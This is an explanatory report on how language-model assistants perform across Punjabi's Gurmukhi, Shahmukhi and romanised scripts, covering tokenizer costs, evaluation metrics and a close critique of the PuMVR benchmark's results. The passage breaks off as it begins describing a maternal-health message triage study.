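# Evaluating language-model assistants in low-resource and multi-script languages

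## Languages with several scripts, and how an assistant is tested in them

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generally answer best in English and less well in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing compared with English. The quality of their answers can also vary within one language, depending on the script the user types in. The difference in a model's performance between two scripts of the same language is called the script gap. Punjabi is a good language in which to look for a script gap because its speakers use three scripts that share no letters.

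### Punjabi and its scripts

Punjabi is an Indo-Aryan language of the Punjab, a region divided between India and Pakistan since 1947. Most of its speakers live in Pakistan. The Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *7th Population & Housing Census 2023* gives Punjabi as the mother tongue of 36.98% of the population. Gallup Pakistan (2024) puts this at almost 89 million people. The census counts Saraiki and Hindko separately, though some linguists class both as Punjabi. India's 2011 census counted about 33 million speakers, three quarters of them in the state of Punjab. Canada and Britain also have large Punjabi-speaking communities.

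Indian offices, schools and newspapers write Punjabi in Gurmukhi, an Indic script that runs from left to right and writes most vowels as signs around a consonant. In Pakistan, people write Punjabi in Shahmukhi, a Perso-Arabic script that runs from right to left, joins its letters and is nearly identical to the Urdu alphabet. The number of people who write in each script is uncertain. Urdu dominates government and schooling in Pakistani Punjab, so many people there speak Punjabi every day but seldom write it. Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina (2026), in *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, estimate 50 million users of Gurmukhi, 60 million of Shahmukhi and 15 million of Latin letters. These estimates are rough at best, since the Gurmukhi figure is well above India's census count.

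Punjabi has two native (established non-Latin) scripts, Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi. In text messages and on social media, many people instead type romanised text, which is Punjabi in Latin letters, usually without a standard spelling. Kumar, Kakadiya and colleagues, in *Sentence-Level Back-Transliteration of Romanized Indian Languages*, report that native-script keyboards exist but users default to Latin letters because typing is faster and easier. Romanised text is still in the user's language rather than English. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the example of the Hindi greeting *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?"), in which the words, grammar and level of politeness are all Hindi. Romanised messages even outnumbered Gurmukhi ones in the Punjabi sample that Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, drew from a maternal-health service in India.

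Other examples include Serbian (Cyrillic and Latin), Kurdish (Arabic, Latin and Cyrillic), Sindhi (Perso-Arabic and Devanagari) and the pair Hindi-Urdu, whose two standard forms sound much alike in conversation but are written in different scripts.

### From letters to tokens

Computers store text as bytes, and nearly all web text uses the UTF-8 encoding. UTF-8 uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a letter of the Arabic script and three for a Gurmukhi character. The seven letters of "Punjabi" therefore take 7 bytes. The Shahmukhi spelling, پنجابی, has six letters and takes 12 bytes. The Gurmukhi spelling, ਪੰਜਾਬੀ, has three consonants and three attached signs, each of which takes three bytes, for a total of 18.

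Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. The model then works on the sequence of numbers rather than on single bytes, so Gurmukhi does not necessarily require two and a half times as much work as Latin letters.

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible byte values. It repeatedly finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, stopping when the vocabulary is full, at around 200,000 entries for OpenAI's recent models. Common English words end up as single tokens. For a script that is rare in the text, the process may stop before it has joined the three bytes of even one character.

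*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) reports such a case. The tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, has no entries for the script of Odia, a language of eastern India, so each Odia character takes three tokens. The tokenizer does have 155 entries containing Gurmukhi characters and 1,569 containing Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

A text's byte count is the most tokens it can need, and the tokenizer's merges determine how far below that the actual count falls. Hindi and Punjabi show the effect of merges, since Devanagari and Gurmukhi characters both take three bytes. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) ran nine public tokenizers on 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into each language, and compared the token counts with those of the English versions. On o200k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's models from GPT-4o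 (2024) to GPT-5 (2025), Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Punjabi 2.62 times and Odia 5.01 times.

The table gives their Punjabi figures for several tokenizers. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Tokenizer | Gurmukhi Punjabi relative to English | Romanised Punjabi relative to Gurmukhi | Urdu relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.92 | 0.26 | 4.36 |
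| Qwen2.5 | 7.26 | 0.28 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.48 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| o200k (GPT-4o to GPT-5) | 2.62 | 0.70 | 1.66 |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Sarvam-1 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 7.41 |

OpenAI cut the number of tokens needed for Gurmukhi text by two thirds when it changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Romanised Punjabi takes fewer tokens than Gurmukhi on the general-purpose tokenizers but more on Sarvam's, so neither script inherently needs more. The romanised column comes from a separate set of 10,000 Wikipedia strings that native speakers had carefully respelled in Latin letters, and hurried chat messages may split into tokens differently.

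Arimbur and colleagues had no Shahmukhi text. The closest substitute is Urdu, which has a nearly identical alphabet. Judging by Urdu, Shahmukhi may need fewer tokens than Gurmukhi on o200k but several times as many on Sarvam-1. This estimate needs to be checked against real Shahmukhi text before anyone relies on it. Claude and Gemini are also missing, because Anthropic and Google publish no tokenizer for them.

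Shravan instead counted tokens per word, a measure called fertility, and found the same pattern. English needed about 1.2 tokens per word on every major tokenizer. Punjabi written in Gurmukhi needed 2.72 on the tokenizer of GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open model of 2025), 2.82 on Gemma-3's, 7.76 on Qwen3's and 8.19 on Llama-3.1's.

Besides scarce training text, the way a tokenizer first splits text can raise these counts. Before any merging, most tokenizers split the text into word-like chunks, and merges can't cross the boundaries between them. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character its number, classes Indic vowel signs as marks, not letters, so a rule that looks for runs of letters will break ਪੰਜਾਬੀ apart in the middle. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) found that the splitting rule largely determines how tokenizers rank on Indic text. Even with a rule that handles the signs properly,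 DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer needs 4.29 tokens per word of Devanagari, which the paper attributes to how little Devanagari was in its training text.

Spacing causes a different difficulty in Shahmukhi. Many letters of the Perso-Arabic script change shape according to their neighbours, and writers put spaces between words inconsistently. *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found word-boundary errors in all three datasets it examined (Urdu, Shahmukhi and Sindhi). In one example, a misplaced boundary changed the tokens for the name Karachi.

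Text that needs more tokens is more expensive to process, because companies charge developers by the token. It also takes longer to produce, and less of it fits within the limited number of tokens a model can hold at once. At 2.62 times the English count, a model can hold 38% as much text. For a hypothetical helpdesk with 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o, Arimbur and colleagues estimate a monthly bill of about 56,600 rupees in English and 148,400 in Punjabi.

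It is much less clear whether the extra tokens also make the answers worse. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared three small models after further training. Gemma-2-2B used the fewest tokens per romanised Nepali word (2.72, against 2.94 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.00 for Qwen2.5-3B), but its output overlapped least with the reference answers. A comparison of three models that also differ in size and training can't settle the question, but it does show that a buyer who picks the model with the lowest token count may pick the worst one.

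### Scarce text and loose spelling

A more obvious explanation for a script gap is that models have seen far more text in some scripts than in others. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) compiles the shares of Indian languages in two common sources of training text. Wikipedia has separate editions for Punjabi's two native scripts. The Western Punjabi edition, in Shahmukhi, holds 0.115% of all Wikipedia articles, and the Gurmukhi edition holds 0.086%. In Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, Hindi accounts for about 0.2% of the data and Urdu for 0.03%. Punjabi does not appear in the paper's Common Crawl list.

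Small shares would matter less if a model could use everything it learned from Gurmukhi text to answer a question in Shahmukhi. Singh and colleagues doubt that this happens easily with Punjabi. The communities that use each script live apart and write about different things, so the same fact may seldom appear in both. They also believe that Gurmukhi has the advantage in training data, because it dominates Punjabi text on the Indian web. Shahmukhi has more Wikipedia articles, but that count doesn't reflect their length or quality. Outsiders mostly can't check which script is more common in a model's training data. Vaidya and colleagues identified 28 models usable in Indian languages, and the developers of only 17 had released any information about training data.

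Romanised text is scarce for a different reason. People write a great deal of it, but *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020), which introduced the Dakshina dataset of native and romanised text in 12 languages, notes that much of it is in messages between individuals and so never becomes available for training.

The text that does become available is spelled irregularly. South Asian languages have no commonly used equivalent of pinyin, the official system for writing Chinese in Latin letters. A table by Kumar and colleagues lists twelve Latin spellings of ਪੰਜਾਬੀ found in their data, or nine ignoring capitalization, including *Punjabi*, *Panjabi*, *panjaabi*, *pajabi* and *punjbai*. Some are surely typos, but a model has to handle those too. The same table lists 40 spellings of the Assamese word for the Assamese language.

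One Latin spelling can also stand for several words. In romanised Hindi, *sir* can be the English form of address or the Hindi word for "head", and *kar* can mean "car" or be part of the verb "to do". Readers tell which is meant from the rest of the sentence, as in *mere sir me dard hai* ("my head hurts"). In Devanagari, the two words written *sir* have different spellings.

Irregular spelling can't be the only reason accuracy falls on romanised text, however. Chinese has a standard romanisation, but *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect models, found that accuracy still fell by 60% on average, relative to the native script, when the test text was romanised Chinese.

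These causes are also hard to separate. A script that is rare in the training text gets few vocabulary entries, so text written in it splits into more tokens. Variant spellings may split into different tokens, and each spelling is rarer than a single standard one would be. When an experimenter retypes a Gurmukhi question in Latin letters, the token count, the familiarity of the text and the regularity of the spelling all change together. The experiment can show that a script gap exists and how large it is, but explaining the gap takes further work.

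### Four ways an answer can fail

Suppose a woman in Ludhiana, in Indian Punjab, types *mere sir vich dard hai, ki karan?* ("my head hurts, what should I do?"). The assistant may misunderstand the question, for instance by reading *sir* as the English word. Or it may understand the question but give wrong advice, such as an unsafe dose of a painkiller.

Even sound advice can come in a script or register that doesn't suit her. She wrote in Latin letters, and an answer in Gurmukhi is useless to her if, like many Punjabi speakers in Pakistan and abroad, she never learned to read it. The register, meaning the level of formality and choice of words, can also be wrong. Official Punjabi in India draws on Sanskrit for its formal vocabulary, and Pakistani Punjabi draws on Persian and Arabic. "Prime minister" is *pardhan mantari* in India and *vazir-e azam* in Pakistan. Transliteration rewrites the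 same words in another script without translating them, so a reader in Lahore would still find the wording of an Indian answer transliterated into Shahmukhi foreign.

The last failure is an answer that is correct and readable but written for a user in another country, such as one that tells her to dial 911, the American emergency number. Localisation goes beyond translation to fit an answer to the user's country, institutions, customs and register. It overlaps with the choice of register, but a reviewer needs different knowledge to check it. A fluent Punjabi speaker from Toronto could spot stilted wording at once but might not know which hospital schemes exist in Ludhiana.

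Recording these failures separately is useful because they need different fixes. If a model can't parse romanised Punjabi, using software to convert the message to Gurmukhi first may help, but it won't stop the model from giving a wrong emergency number.

Khullar and colleagues asked models to sort patients' messages by urgency, and tried to separate errors caused by misunderstanding a message from errors in choosing the label. They had GPT-5.1 read the written reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, for each romanised message that Qwen had sorted wrongly. Among 73 errors on Punjabi messages, GPT-5.1 judged that Qwen had misunderstood the message in 53.4% and had understood it but chosen the wrong label in 46.6%. The split is approximate because both the reasoning and the judgement came from models, but it suggests that many of the errors were not language problems.

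### Scores, agreement and paired tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The contents of the set limit what the score can show, and so does the choice to write the questions in the language or translate them from English. *The Invisible Gap* points out that three widely used tests of question answering, XQuAD, MLQA and IndicQA, contain no romanised text. A model that fails on every romanised message could therefore still score well on all three.

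The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, but it can mislead when one kind of case is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 messages to a health service describe emergencies. A model flags 10 messages, of which 6 are emergencies. Its accuracy is 92%, even though it missed 4 of the 10 emergencies and raised 4 false alarms.

Recall is the share of true cases that the model found, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its flags that were right, which is also 0.60 here. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is 0.60 for emergencies. For the 90 ordinary messages, precision and recall are both 86 out of 90, so F1 is about 0.96. Weighted F1 averages the categories' F1 scores in proportion to their size, which gives 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.92. This score looks excellent even though the model missed four emergencies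 in ten, so anyone who runs such a service should also ask for the recall on emergencies.

Some qualities have no answer key. Whether a reply sounds natural in Punjabi is something that people have to judge, and before trusting their judgements one would like to know whether two of them agree. Raw agreement is too generous a measure, since two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking very hard. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

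kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers judge the same 200 answers as acceptable or not. They agree on 170 (85%), and each approves 160 (80%). If each had approved 80% of the answers at random, both would approve an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 85% agreement is middling in this case.

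Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on how the judgements spread across the categories. When Khullar and colleagues had people label 200 health messages twice, agreement was 87.5%, barely higher than in the invented example, but kappa was 0.74 because the labels fell more evenly into three categories. Chance agreement works out at about 52%. Kappa measures only consistency, so two reviewers who share a mistaken idea of what Pakistani readers find natural will score very well on it.

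Comparing two scripts is fairer when the same questions appear in both, since separate samples may give different scores merely because one has harder questions. For such paired results, McNemar's test sets aside the questions that the model got right in both scripts or wrong in both, and checks whether the rest favour one script more often than chance would explain.

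## Experiments that change only the script of a question

PuMVR (Punjabi Multimodal Visual Reasoning), a benchmark released in June 2026, tests for a script gap by presenting the same questions and answers in Punjabi's three scripts, Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and romanised Punjabi. Each item has a picture, a question about it and four options. In one item, the picture shows a drum, and the question is what this large, two-headed instrument used in Punjabi music is called. The options are tabla, dhol, dholki and mridangam, and the answer is dhol.

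### Two papers and one set of results

The same team has described PuMVR in two papers that give different sizes for it. Singh and colleagues report 375 items in six categories: visual analogies, cultural objects, festivals, landmarks, text inside pictures, and abstract shapes. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026), a longer paper with a fourth author, reports 1,000. The team wrote 1,000 items but ran models on only 375 of them and kept the other 625 for future work. The accuracy tables in the two papers are identical except for a 0.05-point difference in one Claude figure. Every PuMVR result in either paper therefore rests on at most 375 questions.

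Only Singh and colleagues describe the tests with mismatched text inside pictures and with step-by-step reasoning. *Not Truly Multilingual* adds a check of the models' errors and a fuller account of how people reviewed the items.

A researcher wrote the Gurmukhi and romanised versions of the questions, and a consultant wrote the Shahmukhi version. Two paid checkers, native speakers of Punjabi or Urdu, then reviewed all 1,000 items and agreed at least 98.5% of the time on every criterion. They agreed 100% of the time on whether the romanised text was accurate, but that result is hard to interpret because romanised Punjabi has no standard spelling to check against.

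Changing only the script is also difficult. The Shahmukhi version of the drum question keeps *sangeet*, the usual Indian word for music, where a Pakistani writer would more likely use *mausiqi*. The Shahmukhi version of a question about a festival replaces the Sanskrit-derived *sanbandhit* ("related") with the Arabic-derived *mutaliq*. So some Shahmukhi items are Indian Punjabi in Pakistani letters, a combination few people write, and others change words along with the letters. Either could change a model's score for reasons other than script.

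### Accuracy in each script

The team asked each model every question three times, once per script, in separate sessions. The model had to copy out the text of the right option instead of naming its letter, so a model that chose correctly but miscopied the Shahmukhi would have been marked wrong. This seems not to have happened. *Not Truly Multilingual* reports that a check of all 11,250 responses classed 99.59% of the errors as clean choices of a wrong option and the rest as empty replies.

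The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right. The script consistency rate is the percentage it got right in all three scripts. The last column shows what that rate would be if a model's errors in the three scripts were independent.

| Model (release year) | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Romanised | Script consistency rate | Rate if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 90.9 | 86.7 | 86.9 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
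| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 93.9 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 85.6 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 91.4 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 66.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) | 92.0 | 84.5 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) | 83.5 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (2025) | 71.2 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 41.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 68.0 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 41.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024) | 62.1 | 45.9 | 60.3 | 27.5 | 17.2 |
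| InternVL2.5-26B (2024) | 58.9 | 45.6 | 59.7 | 28.0 | 16.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B (2025) | 51.2 | 48.5 | 59.7 | 24.8 | 14.8 |

Even the newest of these models, Grok 4.1 Fast, is about a year older than the leading models of December 2026.

The gap between a model's best and worst script ranged from 4.1 points for Qwen2-VL-72B to 16.3 for Llama-3.2-11B. All ten models did worse in Shahmukhi than in Gurmukhi, by 7.7 points on average. This Shahmukhi gap averaged about 6 points for the four commercial models, which scored highest, and 9 for the six open-weight models. Scores in romanised Punjabi were only 2.2 points lower than in Gurmukhi on average, and two models did better in romanised Punjabi than in any other script.

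Performance differed significantly between Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi for eight of the ten models (McNemar's test, p < 0.05), all except Kimi-VL and Qwen2-VL-72B. Four models differed significantly between Gurmukhi and romanised text, and one of those, Kimi-VL, did better in romanised text. Six models did significantly better in romanised text than in Shahmukhi.

That makes 18 significant results out of 30 tests, where chance alone would produce one or two. The Bonferroni correction, a strict guard against such chance results, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Ten results remain significant after the correction. Six of them are gaps between Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi, including those of Gemini, Claude and Grok, but GPT-4o's gap (p = 0.025) is no longer significant. There is good evidence that these models did worse on PuMVR's Shahmukhi questions, and much weaker evidence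 of a general difference between Gurmukhi and romanised text when the model can see the picture.

Qwen2-VL-72B is the only model with no significant difference between any two scripts. Singh and colleagues suggest that its training data may be more balanced, but its 4.1-point gap is almost the same size as GPT-4o's. One of its accuracies, 83.54%, does not correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 375, so it was probably calculated from fewer answers. Its consistency rate is exactly 205 out of 375. If missing answers were excluded from the accuracies but counted as failures in the consistency rate, that would explain why a model with about 80% accuracy was right in all three scripts only 55% of the time. *Not Truly Multilingual* attributes the small difference between the last two columns to a ceiling effect, but the four commercial models are closer to the ceiling and each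 exceeds its unrelated-errors figure by 9 to 11 points. It would be unwise to choose Qwen2-VL-72B for a Punjabi service based on this result.

### What the script consistency rate measures

Both papers propose the script consistency rate (SCR) as a standard measure for languages with several scripts. For N questions,

SCR = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [G(i) × S(i) × R(i)]

where G(i) is 1 if the model answered question i correctly in Gurmukhi and 0 if it didn't, and S(i) and R(i) do the same for Shahmukhi and romanised text. The product is 1 only when all three answers are right.

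GPT-4o got 341 of the 375 questions right in Gurmukhi, 325 in Shahmukhi and 326 in romanised text. It therefore got at most 325 right in all three, which would give an SCR of 86.7%. It would reach that figure only if every question it missed in Gurmukhi or romanised text was also one it missed in Shahmukhi. If its 34, 50 and 49 errors all fell on different questions, it got only 242 right in all three, for an SCR of 64.5%.

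If GPT-4o's errors in the three scripts were unrelated, it would answer about 68.5% of the questions correctly in all three (0.909 × 0.867 × 0.869). The most it could achieve is 86.7%, its lowest accuracy in any one script. It answered 293 questions correctly in all three, or 78.1%, roughly halfway between those figures. GPT-4o therefore tended to miss the same questions in every script, as one would expect if some questions are harder than others.

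Singh and colleagues subtract 78.1 from GPT-4o's Gurmukhi accuracy of 90.9 and conclude that 12.8% of its knowledge is "orthographically locked", meaning available in one script but not another. *Not Truly Multilingual* more carefully describes the 12.8% as the share of correctly answered items that were inconsistent across scripts. That isn't quite right either, because the 12.8% is 48 of all 375 questions. Those 48 are 14.1% of the 341 questions that GPT-4o got right in Gurmukhi.

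The more serious problem is that accuracy can fall this much when a model must get all three versions right, even if script has no effect. Suppose a model always answers 70% of the questions correctly and, on the other 30%, has an independent 60% chance of answering each version correctly, whatever the script. Its accuracy in each script would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 88%, which is GPT-4o's average. Because it has three chances to err on each question it is unsure of, it would get all three versions right on only 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60³ of the questions, or 76.5%, slightly below GPT-4o's 78.1%.

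The McNemar result suggests this kind of inconsistency. The p-value and the 16-question gap imply that GPT-4o got roughly 30 questions right only in Gurmukhi and about 15 right only in Shahmukhi. A general weakness in Shahmukhi can't explain those 15, which may come from chance or from clearer wording in the Shahmukhi version.

Neither paper reports a control in which the questions are asked three times in Gurmukhi alone. If GPT-4o got 79% of them right all three times, nearly all of its inconsistency would be unrelated to script. If the figure were 90%, most of the 12.8 points would be a real script effect. Repeating an identical prompt would not be quite enough, because the team ran the models at a temperature of 0.1 or 0.2, which makes their answers almost deterministic, and a model might repeat a lucky guess all three times. A fair control would make a small change each time that keeps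 the meaning the same, such as reordering the options or slightly rephrasing the question.

SCR also falls when a model is bad at the task. Kimi-VL's 24.8%, the lowest figure in the study, partly reflects accuracies near 50% in two of the scripts. The share of questions a model got right in its weakest script that it also got right in the others gives a better idea of consistency. This share is 90% for GPT-4o (293 of 325) and 51% for Kimi-VL (93 of 182).

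SCR is still useful because people who switch between scripts want answers that are right in all of them, and SCR measures how often that happens. But determining how much of the shortfall comes from the script also requires the accuracies and a same-script repeat.

### Taking the picture away

The team also tested the models without the pictures. GPT-4o still got 74.1% right in Gurmukhi, about three times what random guessing would give. The text of many questions strongly hints at the answer. One is the analogy "sun : day :: moon : ?", and another is about a large, two-headed drum, which anyone who knows Punjabi music could identify as a dhol.

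Averaged over the ten models, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Condition | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the picture | 55.2 | 50.9 | 48.2 |
| With the picture | 76.3 | 68.6 | 74.1 |

Both papers conclude that pictures raise accuracy uniformly and leave the script gap in place, but the averages don't fit that very well. With the picture, the romanised deficit against Gurmukhi shrank from 7 points to about 2, while the Shahmukhi deficit grew from about 4 points to nearly 8. The romanised deficit may have shrunk because a model that can only partly interpret a romanised question can infer the rest from the picture. It is unclear why this would help less in Shahmukhi.

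The results without pictures are probably more relevant to text-only assistants. In that condition, romanised Punjabi was the worst script for seven of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 74.3% in Gurmukhi to 58.4% in romanised text. Neither paper gives a significance test for this condition, but a difference of 15.9 points on 375 paired questions is too large to be chance. GPT-4o's score fell by 11.7 points. With pictures, the drops for the same two models were only 5.6 and 4.0 points. A buyer who read only the headline table would conclude that romanised Punjabi is nearly as safe as Gurmukhi, which could be badly wrong for typed questions. The condition without pictures is artificial, though, because the models have to answer questions about pictures they can't see.

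### Examples in another script

Models often do better on a task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt. The team gave each model three solved examples, written in the question's script, in another script, or in a mixture. It then calculated a "transfer efficiency", the accuracy with examples in another script divided by the accuracy with examples in the question's script.

This ratio averaged between 98% and 101% for the four commercial models. A model that ignored the examples altogether would score 100%, so a ratio near 100% is not by itself evidence of transfer between scripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 93.9% in Gurmukhi with no examples and only 95.5% with three Gurmukhi ones. When the examples help so little, the ratio can't show whether what they teach transfers to another script.

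The results for Llama-3.2-11B are more informative because examples did help it. Its accuracy in Shahmukhi was 45.9% with no examples, 64.3% with three Shahmukhi examples and about 62.7% with three romanised ones. Three Gurmukhi examples didn't help, leaving accuracy at about 43%. Singh and colleagues describe this last result as a "33% intelligence loss", but it is only about 3 points lower than with no examples. The romanised result, by contrast, shows that the model did use examples in one script to answer questions in another.

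Some models got worse when given examples. Qwen2-VL-72B dropped from 83.5% in Gurmukhi to 33.6% after seeing three Gurmukhi examples, not far above guessing. Grok 4.1 Fast fell about 10 points on romanised questions when its examples were in Gurmukhi. *Not Truly Multilingual* acknowledges that the prompt's wording and the choice of examples, neither of which was varied, may have contributed. Models may also have copied the script of their examples and answered romanised questions in Gurmukhi, which would be marked wrong even if they had chosen the right option. The published check for formatting errors covers only the main experiment, so it can't rule this out.

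### Text inside the picture

Singh and colleagues also tested pictures that contain writing, such as a café sign reading "Amritsari Cafe" in Gurmukhi. They varied the script of the sign and the script of the question separately, which gives nine combinations. The accuracies all differ in steps of 5 percentage points, which suggests that each combination had 20 questions and that a single answer changes the accuracy by 5 points.

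The four commercial models had the most trouble reading Shahmukhi in pictures. Averaged over all three question scripts, they got 79.2% right when the writing in the picture was in Shahmukhi, 95.0% when it was in Gurmukhi and 99.6% when it was in Latin letters. Asking the question in a different script from the picture made little difference. They averaged about 93% when the scripts matched and 90% when they didn't.

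When the sign was in Gurmukhi, the six open models all scored at least 20 points lower if the question was in Shahmukhi instead of Gurmukhi. Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 85% to 35%. Romanising the question did not lower their scores. Twenty questions is a very small sample, but a drop of this size in all six models is unlikely to be chance.

The images may partly explain the commercial models' trouble. *Not Truly Multilingual* states that AI tools generated about 95% of PuMVR's images, and lists flaws in them as a possible confound. Image generators often garble writing. If they garbled joined Perso-Arabic letters more than Latin ones, a model would lose marks for failing to read a badly drawn sign. The curators reviewed the images by hand, which reduces this risk, but testing the models on photographs of real Pakistani shop signs would show whether the generated images were a cause.

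### Does script change what the model associates with a picture?

Singh and colleagues claim that when they asked GPT-4o in Gurmukhi about a picture of a festival, it focused on Sikh cultural markers, but shifted to Islamic features when they asked the same question in Shahmukhi. This is plausible, since Gurmukhi is closely tied to Sikh scripture and most people who read Shahmukhi are Muslim. A model that has learned these associations might well rely on them.

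The evidence for this claim is one sentence in the paper's review of earlier work. Singh and colleagues do not identify the picture, quote the answers, or say how many pictures they tried or how often the shift occurred. *Not Truly Multilingual* does not repeat it.

Their step-by-step reasoning experiment comes closest to a test. On 225 of the items, they told each model, in the script of the question, to list what it saw, restate the question and reason to an answer in five steps. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed in Gurmukhi (91.5%) but fell by 20.4 points in Shahmukhi, to 66.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by 34.4 points in Gurmukhi but held steady in Shahmukhi. The paper interprets these swings as a sign that script changes how a model reasons. However, it reports only accuracies, which can't show whether a model's reasoning involved Sikhs, Muslims or neither.

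The swings have other possible causes too. The Shahmukhi instructions use the Sanskrit-derived words *prashan* and *uttar* for "question" and "answer", where Pakistani readers would expect *sawal* and *jawab*. The paper also lists a limit of 128 tokens on each reply for all its experiments. Five steps of reasoning in Gurmukhi would rarely fit into that, and a reply cut off before its conclusion would count as wrong. Given GPT-4o's score of 91.5%, the limit may not always have applied, or the scoring may have allowed for it. This is worth checking before drawing conclusions about Gemini's collapse.

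The multiple-choice questions aren't well suited to finding religious steering. The festival question printed in the paper, about a bonfire, offers Lohri, Vaisakhi, Diwali and Gurpurab as answers. None is a Muslim festival, so a model's answer could not reveal a lean towards Islam in Shahmukhi.

A proper test would use pictures that could fit either community, ask for open-ended descriptions in all three scripts, and repeat each question several times. People who didn't know which script each description came from would then count the Sikh and Muslim references. They would also need to decide what counts as a fault. Someone who writes in Shahmukhi probably lives in Pakistan, so guessing Eid for an ambiguous picture of a crowd may be sensible localisation, but reporting Islamic features in a picture of Lohri would be a mistake.

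The same link between script and culture makes the accuracy gaps harder to interpret. Another printed item asks which Sikh shrine a picture shows, and all four options are Sikh sites. If more has been written about those sites in Gurmukhi, a model could do worse in Shahmukhi because of the subject rather than because it reads the script poorly. Both papers acknowledge this problem. Singh and colleagues included the abstract-shape questions partly as a culture-free comparison, but they did not publish results by category, so readers can't make the comparison.

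Serbian avoids much of the problem because the same people write about the same things in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian for this reason. It presents matching sentences in the two scripts, with similar token counts, to five of Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It examines the models' internal activity instead of their answers, so it complements a test like PuMVR but can't replace one.

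### Tests without pictures

Large script effects were already apparent in 2023. In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 translate English sentences into eight languages that each have two scripts. They scored the translations with chrF, a 100-point measure of how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference. The higher-scoring script in each pair scored 14.3 points higher on average, and 12.0 points higher when the prompt included five examples. Arabic translations scored 53.8 in Arabic script and 22.8 in Latin letters. The set included no Punjabi pair, the model is long out of date, and translating into a script tests writing more than understanding.

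A more recent paper from a different team, *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026), tests whether models grasp implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Punjabi item, a character turns up late and an aunt remarks that the VIP has arrived, so the programme can begin. The model has to recognise the sarcasm. One native speaker per language wrote the items, and the team reviewed them together.

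The main results use romanised text, but all the multiple-choice questions were also run in native script. Across languages and models, accuracy was 76.5% in native script and 70.6% in romanised text. Qwen3-32B (2025) scored 23.0 points higher in native script for Malayalam, and Cohere's Command-A (2025) scored 17.8 points higher for Tamil. Command-A scored the same in both scripts for Hindi and slightly lower in native script for Malayalam.

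Qwen3-32B also did slightly worse on Punjabi in Gurmukhi than in Latin letters. This is a reason not to assume that native script is always safer, but it isn't strong evidence that Latin letters are better. The fractions in *VakyArth*'s results imply only about 39 multiple-choice questions in Punjabi, so each is worth 2.6 percentage points and the difference may be only one or two questions. *VakyArth* reports no significance test for the script comparison and doesn't name all the models included in it, although the study as a whole tested five.

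These results agree reasonably well with PuMVR's. In both, models score modestly higher on average in Gurmukhi or another native script than in Latin letters, though the gap varies by model and sometimes reverses. Khullar and colleagues gave five models the same health messages in native and Latin script and found a similar average gap, with scores 5.4 points lower for the romanised messages. None of these other tests includes Shahmukhi, so the evidence that models do worse in it comes only from PuMVR's 375 questions.

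## Messages sent to a maternal-health service in India

Researchers wrote PuMVR's questions to test models, but Khullar and colleagues used WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers had sent to an unnamed Indian non-profit. They asked models to triage the messages by urgency and compared the results for native-script and romanised messages. Their paper first appeared in December 2025, and they have since revised it, changing some of the findings.

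### The messages and their labels

The non-profit had about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations from the study period. The team drew 3,153 single messages from them, stratifying the sample to cover every language and a range of message lengths. The 321 English messages served as a baseline, and the table shows the rest.

| Language | Native script | Romanised | Romanised share |
|---|---|---|---|
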